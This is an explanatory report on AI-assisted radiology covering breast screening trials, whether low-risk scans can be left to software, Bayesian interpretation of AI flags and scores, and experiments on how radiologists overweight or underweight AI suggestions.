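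The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there that starting is fairly easy, since in principle a programme only has to integrate the software into its existing IT systems. The Aberdeen study suggests more caution, because a coding error in an old IT system ended idle sessions after 30 minutes and kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI.

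### Other evidence on outcomes

PRAIM, a German study, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of them. The software tagged 59% of this group's scans as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious scans, it displayed nothing unless a radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious, and then it showed an alert marking the suspicious area.

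The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their reading for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer. The radiologists rejected the alert for the other 1,156, and researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn how often rejecting it was a mistake. Scans with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 16 seconds for those tagged normal and 30 for the rest.

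After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This made cancer more common among the scans read without AI, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, which raises more concern than MASAI does that some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the paper's authors.

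*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, where AI-assisted reading is in routine use, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the amount of reading fell by a third. These changes are in the same direction as the Swedish and German results, but a comparison over time cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes.

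There is much less outcome evidence outside breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy as the other field in which randomised trials support a benefit. In colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on live video while the doctor moves the camera. Because the doctor and the AI look at the same time, those trials cannot show whether AI should sort scans or clear them alone. For the invented hospital's clot assistant, the published gain is in how quickly patients with clots get a report, which does not establish that radiologists miss fewer clots.

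### Should anyone read the low-risk scans?

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because its approach still requires at least one of them to read each scan. There is disagreement about whether a programme could drop this remaining human reading for low-risk scans.

#### The case for leaving them to the AI

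More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal scans. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which software classified low-risk scans as normal by itself and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Reading workload fell by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, although the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The extra cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, since a scan the AI has cleared can't add a cancer. The study therefore supports combining AI clearance with AI-supported reading, but radiologists might have found slightly more cancers if they had read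 every scan with AI support.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal in PRAIM, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have stayed 16.7% above standard double reading. In the older Norwegian data analysed in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, leaving examinations in the lower half of the AI's ten-point scale unread would have removed a similar share, 54%, and missed 15 of 949 screen-detected cancers (1.6%). *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) notes that the strategy proposed in a newer Norwegian study of three-dimensional mammograms would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

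Another argument for dividing the work is that radiologists and AI read poorly together. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar want separate roles for each, with some cases handled entirely by one or the other. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". If he is right, a quick human look at a scan already labelled normal may add less safety than it appears to. Both men ask for pilot programmes before wide use. The head of New York City's public hospital system goes further, saying AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed it, with major savings, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

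#### The case for keeping a reader

The main objection to AI-only reading is that it leaves some women's cancers with no chance of detection at that screening. In PRAIM, radiologists who used the AI viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or one in about 7,700. In the comparison group, read without the viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had also classed as normal, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less thorough, but the numbers are small and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so chance or selection could also explain the gap. Still, the 20 cancers found among the tagged scans may be fewer than careful readers would have found.

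At those rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women and left 57% of the scans unread would miss between 7 and 13 of the roughly 620 cancers that screening finds. The German calculation suggests that better detection in the remaining scans could more than make up for this. But the women who benefit would be different from those whose cancers the AI missed, and a programme would have to justify that trade-off to the people it invites.

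Rare misses are also hard to count. A hospital might read several thousand low-risk scans before finding one missed cancer, and once people stop reading them, a miss is found only through symptoms or at the next screening. The time between screenings depends on the programme. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported on a 2025 study in which researchers concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk AI results in an annual programme. The UK invites women every three years, so a missed cancer there could grow for three times as long before the next mammogram.

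An AI may also need recalibration when it is used with a different population or different equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites and found that the data differed enough from those of the earlier test that the threshold needed recalibration. In Aberdeen, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of new software in the mammography machines. The vendor had advised recalibration, but the researchers had neither the time nor the approvals for it. People also had to read 1,260 examinations that the AI left unread because they fell outside its intended use.

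A workload saving at one centre may not carry over to another. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* modelled AI-only reading of straightforward prostate MRI scans at three centres. With the same permitted loss of specificity, the workload fell by 20% at one centre, by 10% at another and not at all at the third. This was a simulation on stored scans, so it is not firm evidence about patient outcomes, but the results suggest that a centre should calculate its own saving before it accepts any extra risk.

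On balance, the evidence favours AI-supported screening with one reader over standard double reading, at least in programmes like Sweden's, but it does not yet support removing that reader. The reported losses from removing the reader are low enough to justify further trials, but the figures come mostly from modelling or retrospective data, and researchers have not yet followed enough women to know how many interval cancers would result.

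#### What current authorisations allow

In the United States, triage software may not remove a scan from the reading queue, so a product authorised only for triage cannot clear low-risk scans. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore according to IntuitionLabs, works without a clinician's reading only in eye screening. The petition to exempt radiology AI from premarket notification appears to have failed, since AuntMinnie reported in April 2026 that the FDA had rejected its arguments.

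European regulators have allowed at least one autonomous radiology product. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, a copy of an older news report, relays the company Oxipit's statement that its ChestLink software was cleared to read chest X-rays without a radiologist. However, clearing a device does not change a screening programme's rules. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and the legal position assessed, followed by guidelines that define when AI-supported interpretation may replace human double reading.

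### Choosing an arrangement

The more common a condition is, the more missed cases there will be among the unflagged scans. In the earlier example, where 10% of lung-artery scans show clots, about one unflagged scan in 160 contains a clot. Among the unflagged German mammograms, one in several thousand contained a cancer. The invented hospital should therefore have a radiologist read every lung-artery scan, however well other software has performed in breast-screening trials.

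The harm of a miss can rule out AI-only reading even when the finding is rare. An untreated clot in the lung can kill within days, so it is not acceptable to wait for symptoms to reveal the error. A slow-growing cancer may still be treatable at the next screening, if that screening is soon. If a miss would be severe and staff are available, the safest choice is for the radiologist to read first and the AI to prompt another look, because every scan then gets an unaided human reading. This approach takes more work, and the hospital must be able to handle the extra recalls or tests.

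Staffing matters most when the other two considerations leave a choice. A screening programme that has two readers per scan but struggles to keep them can use AI to sort scans into single and double reading, for which MASAI provides randomised evidence, or make AI one of the two readers. A programme with one reader per scan should use AI to support that reader, because replacing the reader would leave scans with no human reading. If a staff shortage would otherwise delay readings for months, AI-only reading of the lowest-risk group may become defensible, as long as the device's authorisation and the programme's rules permit it. Before relying on AI-only reading, the programme should have radiologists read that group without seeing the AI's result, for long enough to estimate how many cancers the software misses locally.

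## Interpreting a single AI result

In the invented hospital, a radiologist reads every CT scan of the lung arteries and then considers the software's result. How much that result should change the radiologist's mind depends on how likely the patient was to have a clot to begin with, how often the software is wrong, and whether the radiologist and the software tend to make mistakes on the same scans.

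### A procedure for one scan

1. Check that the scan falls within the tool's intended use. If it doesn't, set the AI's result aside and read the scan without it.
2. Read the images and the referral, and reach an answer.
3. Open the AI output. Note whether the software flagged the scan, where it put the mark and whether it finished the analysis.
4. Weigh the result against the patient's risk and the answer from step 2.
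5. If the two conflict, look again, and ask a colleague if a second look doesn't settle the matter.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.

The clinician checks scope before weighing the result because the assistant's error rates come from tests on adults with correctly timed contrast. For the 15-year-old's routine chest CT, nobody knows how often a flag would be right or how often an unflagged scan would contain a clot. Step 3 includes checking that the analysis finished, because a scan without marks may never have reached the software, as happened with thousands of women's images in Aberdeen.

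In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls the order of reading "a clinical decision, not an interface preference". He considers reading the scan before seeing the AI result the easiest protection against anchoring, which means staying too close to an answer someone else has already given. The protection is incomplete in the invented hospital because the assistant moves flagged scans up the queue. A radiologist who opens a promoted scan can guess that the software flagged it, but not which area it marked.

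For step 6, Pesapane recommends writing one line whenever the radiologist overrules the model or the model changes the radiologist's mind. It might read: "AI marked right lower lobe artery; breathing blur, artery fills normally on adjacent slices; no clot." He argues that after a year these lines would show where the tool fails in that department, which the department could not learn from any published study.

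### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance

Some tools show a score as well as a mark, and the score may be only a ranking. Hologic's Genius AI Detection, for example, marks suspicious areas on three-dimensional mammograms and scores each from 1 to 100 by how suspicious it looks compared with known cancers in a database. The whole examination gets the highest of these scores, or 0 if nothing is marked. Neither score is a probability of malignancy, as two Hologic employees explain in *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD* (Kshirsagar and Smith, 2024).

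They used test data to estimate how the scores would be distributed among 100,000 women in a screening population where 5.1 per 1,000 have cancer. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give the sensitivity and specificity if the software flagged every score in that row or higher.

| Score | Women with cancer | Women without | Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
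| 76–100 | 164 | 4,234 | 1 in 27 | 32% | 96% |
| 51–75 | 149 | 8,770 | 1 in 60 | 61% | 87% |
| 26–50 | 168 | 22,529 | 1 in 135 | 94% | 64% |
| 1–25 | 10 | 9,979 | 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 54% |
| 0 | 19 | 53,979 | 1 in 2,800 | 100% | 0% |

A woman with a score of 87 is in the top row, where about one in 27 women has cancer. Her chance of having cancer is therefore about 4%, not 87%. A 4% chance is still about seven times the average for the women screened.

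A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of disease, so that about 20% of scans scored at 20% show the disease. Discrimination is the ability to give diseased scans higher scores than healthy ones. Dividing every score by ten changes the calibration but not the discrimination, because the ranking stays the same. Kshirsagar and Smith's table is in effect a calibration, because it converts a ranking into a frequency.

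Some products' scores work differently from Hologic's. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a briefing from the body that advises the English health service on new technology, describes the case score of a rival product, ProFound AI, as the likelihood that a malignancy is present. A radiologist cannot tell from the number alone which kind of score it is, so the hospital has to ask the manufacturer, and also ask which patients' data were used to calibrate it. Most of the mammography AI studies in NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* used sets of examinations with extra cancers added. A score calibrated on such a set would overstate the risk in ordinary screening.

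Reducing a score to a flag discards information. With a threshold of 26, the Hologic software would flag scores of 27 and 99 alike. The threshold also affects how likely cancer is when a scan isn't flagged. If the software flagged only scores of 76 or more, about one in 280 unflagged women would have cancer, compared with one in 2,200 at a threshold of 26. A radiologist who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how reassuring an unflagged scan is.

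### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the clot assistant gives only a flag, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 4,000 patients, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many patients have a clot.

| | 15% have a clot | 2% have a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Clot, flagged | 540 | 72 |
| Clot, not flagged | 60 | 8 |
| No clot, flagged | 170 | 196 |
| No clot, not flagged | 3,230 | 3,724 |
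| Chance that a flag is right | 540 of 710 (76%) | 72 of 268 (27%) |
| Chance that a missing flag is right | 3,230 of 3,290 (98%) | 3,724 of 3,732 (99.8%) |

The software performs equally well in both columns. The second column has so many more patients without clots that even a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are patients with clots. The 98% in the first column also needs careful interpretation, since one unflagged patient in 55 has a clot.

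Odds make the same calculation quick enough to repeat for each patient. The odds of a clot are the number of patients with one divided by the number without, so at 15% they are 600 to 3,400, or 0.176. The software flags 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. Among flagged patients, the odds are therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as high. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio of a positive result, and the rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

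odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

At a starting probability of 15%, the new odds are 0.176 × 18 = 3.18. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, here 3.18 ÷ 4.18 = 76%. At 2%, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.367, which is a probability of 27%. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. At 15%, a negative result reduces the odds to 0.019, a 1.8% chance of a clot, so it is right 98% of the time.

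The reason for referral affects how likely a patient is to have the condition, before considering the AI result. The risk is well above the hospital's average for a patient with a swollen leg after recent surgery, but below average for a young patient with a cough and no other risk factors. The same flag therefore deserves different weight in each case, and even a rough estimate of the starting risk is better than none.

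The invented error rates are realistic. A review, *Advancements in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in the Radiological Detection*, cites a test in which one authorised clot detector had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 94.8%. The reported positive predictive value was 89.5%, which is possible only if about a third of the scans showed clots. In a hospital where 15% of scans show clots, about 76% of the scans flagged by the same software would show one.

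A score allows a finer calculation than a flag, because each range of scores has its own likelihood ratio. Kshirsagar and Smith's counts give ratios of about 7.6 for a score in the top band, 1.5 for a score from 26 to 50, and 0.07 for a score of 0. A score of 40 on a mammogram should therefore hardly change the radiologist's estimate.

### Adding the radiologist's own reading

Now suppose the radiologist, before opening the AI output, also thought there was a clot. Combining the two results requires a likelihood ratio for the radiologist's reading. If radiologists looking at images of this quality think they see a clot in 60% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't, the ratio is 6. This is low for a finished report but reasonable for a hesitant first look at a poor scan.

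Multiplying again gives odds of 3.18 × 6 = 19.1 to 1, or a 95% chance of a clot. But the second multiplication is correct only if the radiologist and the software err independently. Among patients without a clot, the radiologist must be no more likely to make a false finding on scans the software wrongly flagged than on other scans.

A radiologist's agreement with an AI flag is weaker evidence of a clot if the two tend to make the same errors. Of the 540 true flags, the radiologist agrees with 324. If errors are independent, the radiologist also agrees with 17 of the 170 false flags, so 324 of the 341 agreed flags are correct, or 95%. But suppose many of the false flags came from breathing blur, which causes dark patches that also look like clots to a person. The radiologist might then agree with 68 of the 170, and only 324 of the 392 agreed flags would be correct, or 83%. The chance that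 an agreed flag is false would rise from 5% to 17%, even if the radiologist's error rate over all 4,000 scans stayed the same.

Obvious clots have a slight opposite effect, because the radiologist and the software are both likely to find them. But even if the software had flagged every clot the radiologist found, the figure would rise only from 83% to 84%. Reading the scan before seeing the software's mark matters statistically because, if the radiologist simply accepted the mark, the second reading would add nothing and the chance would stay at 76%.

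The AI and the clinician could plausibly make errors for the same reasons in this task. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, attributes a high risk of false positives on these scans to artefacts, and missed clots to their small size. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, researchers attributed some of the AI's false flags to streak artefacts, the bright and dark lines that dense material can cast across a CT image. If the AI and the clinician both overlook small clots, two clear readings are less reassuring than they seem.

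Only data can show how often the AI and radiologists make the same errors. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which covers three centres, reports 43 errors by the AI, 29 by radiologists and 7 by the two combined. At least 36 of the AI's errors therefore disappeared in the combined reading, which suggests that most were not shared. Other studies cannot detect shared errors. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI with the original reports on 3,316 patients and sent only the disagreements for further review, so a scan on which both were wrong would have counted as correct for both.

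In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model evidence as a collection of cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the human and the AI are equally skilled, the correct weight for each one's log odds is 1/(1 + overlap). Each opinion counts in full when there is no overlap, for two-thirds when half the cues are shared, and for half when the overlap is complete, so two identical opinions carry the weight of one.

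In this model, a person who ignores the overlap but fully trusts the AI can become less accurate as the AI improves, once the overlap exceeds one-half. If the person gives the AI only a quarter of the weight that full trust would, this can happen only when the overlap exceeds 87.5%. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who ignores the overlap. Kong and colleagues' data come from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot, so they don't measure the overlap in radiology.

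### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

A clot can still be likely after a radiologist hesitantly rejects an AI flag. With the same invented figures, a negative reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, which leaves a 59% chance of a clot if the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's. A heatmap can show where to look, but not whether the AI is right. The radiologist should go back to the marked spot, follow the artery through the neighbouring slices and consider whether blur or a streak explains the dark patch.

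When the AI and the radiologist disagree, how likely each is to be right depends on which of them reported a clot. In the study of 3,316 patients, the AI missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 60 clots and reported 9 that were not there. Because the review covered only disagreements, the AI must have been right on 60 of the 62 scans that it alone called positive, and the radiologists on 23 of the 32 that they alone called positive. A radiologist using that product should therefore be very slow to dismiss a flag, but should also not disregard a visible clot because the software left it unmarked.

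The advice could change with another product. At the three centres, the AI raised 36 false alarms and the radiologists 12, so radiologists there had more reason to doubt a flag they could not confirm. But an apparent false alarm may be a finding the radiologist missed. In the abdominal CT study, the AI flagged seven scans whose original reports mentioned no clot, and a review found clots in three of them.

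If the clinician is still unsure after a second look, a colleague who has seen neither the clinician's reading nor the AI result can give a more independent opinion than one who knows both. The referring doctor may need to know that the finding is uncertain, because the choice may then be between treatment and another test.

### How radiologists weigh AI results: the Agarwal experiment

The calculations above describe how a radiologist ought to combine evidence. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how radiologists do this in practice. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, and with both. The history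 included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each finding.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
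- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

The last two versions reveal how one person's estimate for one patient changes when the AI's probability appears.

Five chest specialists at another hospital set the standard for comparison. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Each participant's error was the difference between the probability they stated and that standard, so a radiologist who gave 30% to a finding that was present had an error of 0.70. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

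Without AI predictions or clinical history, radiologists' average error was 0.226. AI predictions changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average improvement of more than about 2%. Clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%, a small but statistically significant reduction. Giving radiologists both produced no detectable extra benefit.

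Participants moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's when they saw its predictions, and they were roughly 4% slower. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by how well each ranked scans with a finding above scans without one. The average effect combined gains and losses. AI helped when its own probability was close to zero and when the radiologist was unsure, but it did harm when its probability was in the middle range or when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent.

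Some of these results depend on the standard used. The five specialists had the clinical histories, which favours participants who also had them. When the researchers built a standard from participants' readings without history, the benefit of history disappeared. When they used participants' readings with history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists. The lack of a clear benefit from AI is more robust, as the effect of AI ranged from 0.006 better to 0.019 worse across six alternative analyses.

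#### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

To explain the result, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule with a weight on each source, applied to logarithms so that the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds after AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's result + d × log odds from own reading

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that accounted for the information already in the reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.87, and the likelihood ratio did not account for that information. The participants gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have, which the researchers call automation neglect, and treated it as independent of their own.

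The clot example shows roughly how large the effect is, although the weights come from a different task. The radiologist's positive reading alone implies a 51% chance of a clot. A weight of 0.26 effectively reduces the flag's likelihood ratio from 18 to about 2, so the estimate rises only to 69%. The correct answer was 95% with independent errors and 83% with the shared blur.

The worse decisions must have come from ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own, which can move an estimate the wrong way. Underweighting the AI's result could not have caused them alone, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still gets some of the benefit. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an airspace opacity at 40%, and the AI then gives 30%. The finding is present in about 15% of cases, so the radiologist takes 30% as further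 evidence for it and raises the estimate. But the AI's figure is based on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives more than 30% for shadows like this one, the radiologist should lower the estimate.

The researchers estimated that participants who treated the evidence as independent would move the wrong way in 21.5% of cases, and in those cases AI increased the average error by 0.043. In 24.7% of cases, they would move the right way without going too far, and AI reduced the error by 0.111. In the remaining 53.8%, they would move the right way but might go too far, and AI increased the error by 0.033. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

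Some support for the underweighting comes from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, which also finds automation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows theoretically that an informative AI result can worsen the decisions of someone who ignores the overlap.

#### Dividing cases between AI and radiologist

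Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. When the AI gave a probability near zero, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse with its prediction than without it.

The best division of cases between AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Rajpurkar co-wrote the paper and also made the call for separate roles that RSNA publicised, so the two are not independent support for the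 idea.

This division would not suit the invented hospital's clot assistant, which is not authorised to clear scans alone. The experiment also assigned one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reading a chest scan must also notice any pneumonia or tumour that nobody asked about. The researchers say their approach fits best when the treating doctor already knows which finding matters.

The experiment has other limitations. Participants used a slider to give probabilities instead of writing reports, and their answers did not affect patient care. The researchers judged those answers against expert opinion because many chest findings have no definitive test. CheXpert is an academic model trained on X-rays, so the results may not apply to a current CT product or to AI that drafts text. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison of updating models.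 In an earlier draft from June 2023, Agarwal and colleagues reported 180 radiologists and an AI that performed better than almost two-thirds of them, and those older figures still circulate.

The participants also had little chance to learn how this AI behaved. Before they began, they saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions and some statistics on its accuracy. About 60% had used radiology AI before, but a department that has recorded a year of disagreements with one product would know much more about when to believe it. The researchers leave it to longer studies to determine whether that knowledge would correct the weights.

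## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight on average, but that average covers both right and wrong predictions. To study the wrong ones separately, researchers assemble a set of scans with known answers, including some for which the AI output is wrong, and ask clinicians to read them all. The errors may be real mistakes by commercial software or false suggestions that the researchers wrote.

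To measure how AI errors affect clinicians, some researchers compare clinicians' accuracy on scans the AI gets wrong with their accuracy on scans it gets right. Others have the same clinicians read the same scans with and without AI, which is more informative because real software tends to fail on difficult scans. Suppose radiologists using the software are right on 90% of scans when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If they would have read 65% of the scans it got wrong correctly without it, its errors lowered their accuracy by five percentage points, rather than the 30 that the first method suggests.

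### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. It asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for findings on breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by a fictitious AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

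| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were within three points of each other. They differed clearly only when the suggestions were wrong, so a department that looked only at cases in which its AI was right would struggle to tell which radiologists would notice an error.

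These falls probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Researchers who invent the errors can also attach a wrong category to a mammogram that most radiologists would grade correctly, whereas real software is more likely to fail where radiologists struggle too. And because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, each fall combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

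The experiment's high error rate increases the total number of mistakes, but radiologists who keep noticing bad suggestions may also become wary and reject more of them. A radiologist who has seen several hundred correct results in a row might be more likely to accept the next wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in routine work.

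### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's real errors. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

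On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (ten cancers) to 39% with AI (five or six). The additional misses are omission errors, and the difficulty of the scans cannot explain the drop because the scans were the same in both rounds.

The study has a weakness in that the unaided round always came first. By the second round, readers may have become less willing to recall women for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having grown used to the test. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and specificity did rise on the scans that the software had wrongly marked. If half the readers had started with AI, the researchers could have separated this change from the software's effect. The 32-point fall looks too large for this change alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain with ten readers and 14 cancers. Memory is a smaller worry, because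 readers who remembered the scans should have done better the second time.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limitations that the researchers acknowledge. They tested one vendor's product, the readers had little experience of using AI, and the software had correctly left very few scans unmarked. Cancers also made up two-thirds of the scans. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the attention researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the share in North American screening at about 0.4% and warns that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer. The 71% may therefore overstate how well clinicians read scans without AI, and nobody knows whether the loss with AI would be larger or smaller in an ordinary session.

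### False findings that the software marks

False marks had the opposite effect on the same readers. Of the 14 healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, the typical reader cleared three unaided and five or six with AI, raising median specificity from 21% to 39%. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false marks, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why readers would do better with a false mark than with no mark.

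The scores beside the marks may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy mammogram on which the software marked three regions, scoring them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had reported a false finding there when they read alone, but only two did with AI. A reader who has already noticed an odd-looking area could take a score of 35 as reassurance. The marks count as errors because the threshold was only 10, but their low scores were a fair reason to doubt them. If this explanation is right, the readers were following the AI on these scans just as they were on the missed cancers.

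False marks did more harm in a German experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Ten scans had at least one false mark from a commercial AI program, and on the other ten every mark was correct. The radiologists read each scan with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. Each session included both kinds of reading, so the AI readings did not always come second. The set-up encouraged reliance on the AI, because the radiologists first saw five correct examples and were told to look at the AI's marks before the plain images.

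The participants were three residents (doctors still training in radiology), three qualified radiologists and three specialist neuroradiologists. Each group gave 30 ratings of the ten false findings without AI and 30 with it. The residents rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" 19 times without AI but only 7 times with it. The qualified radiologists' count fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance, and the neuroradiologists' count stayed at 19.

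A resident who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" has not yet made a commission error. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few readings the drop was not statistically significant. The harm is clearer in their recommendations, as they advised a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings instead of 9. The residents also gained the most from the software when it was right, finding 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI.

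### Correct judgements that clinicians abandon

None of these studies counted how often a clinician was right alone and then went wrong because of the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, attempted this in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope. Twenty-eight participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

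In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. This percentage understates how often wrong predictions overturned correct judgements, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start, and this kind of error was impossible in those. If, hypothetically, the participant had been right alone and the AI wrong in 100 assessments, wrong predictions would have overturned 38% of those correct judgements.

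The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a good deal, and a pathologist who first says 27% might say 23% two weeks later even without AI advice. A second round without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Participants moved to the AI's side of the 25% cut-off 67 times, and only 29 of these moves were corrections. Yet the AI reduced the average error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. A tool can evidently improve estimates on average while worsening decisions that depend on a cut-off.

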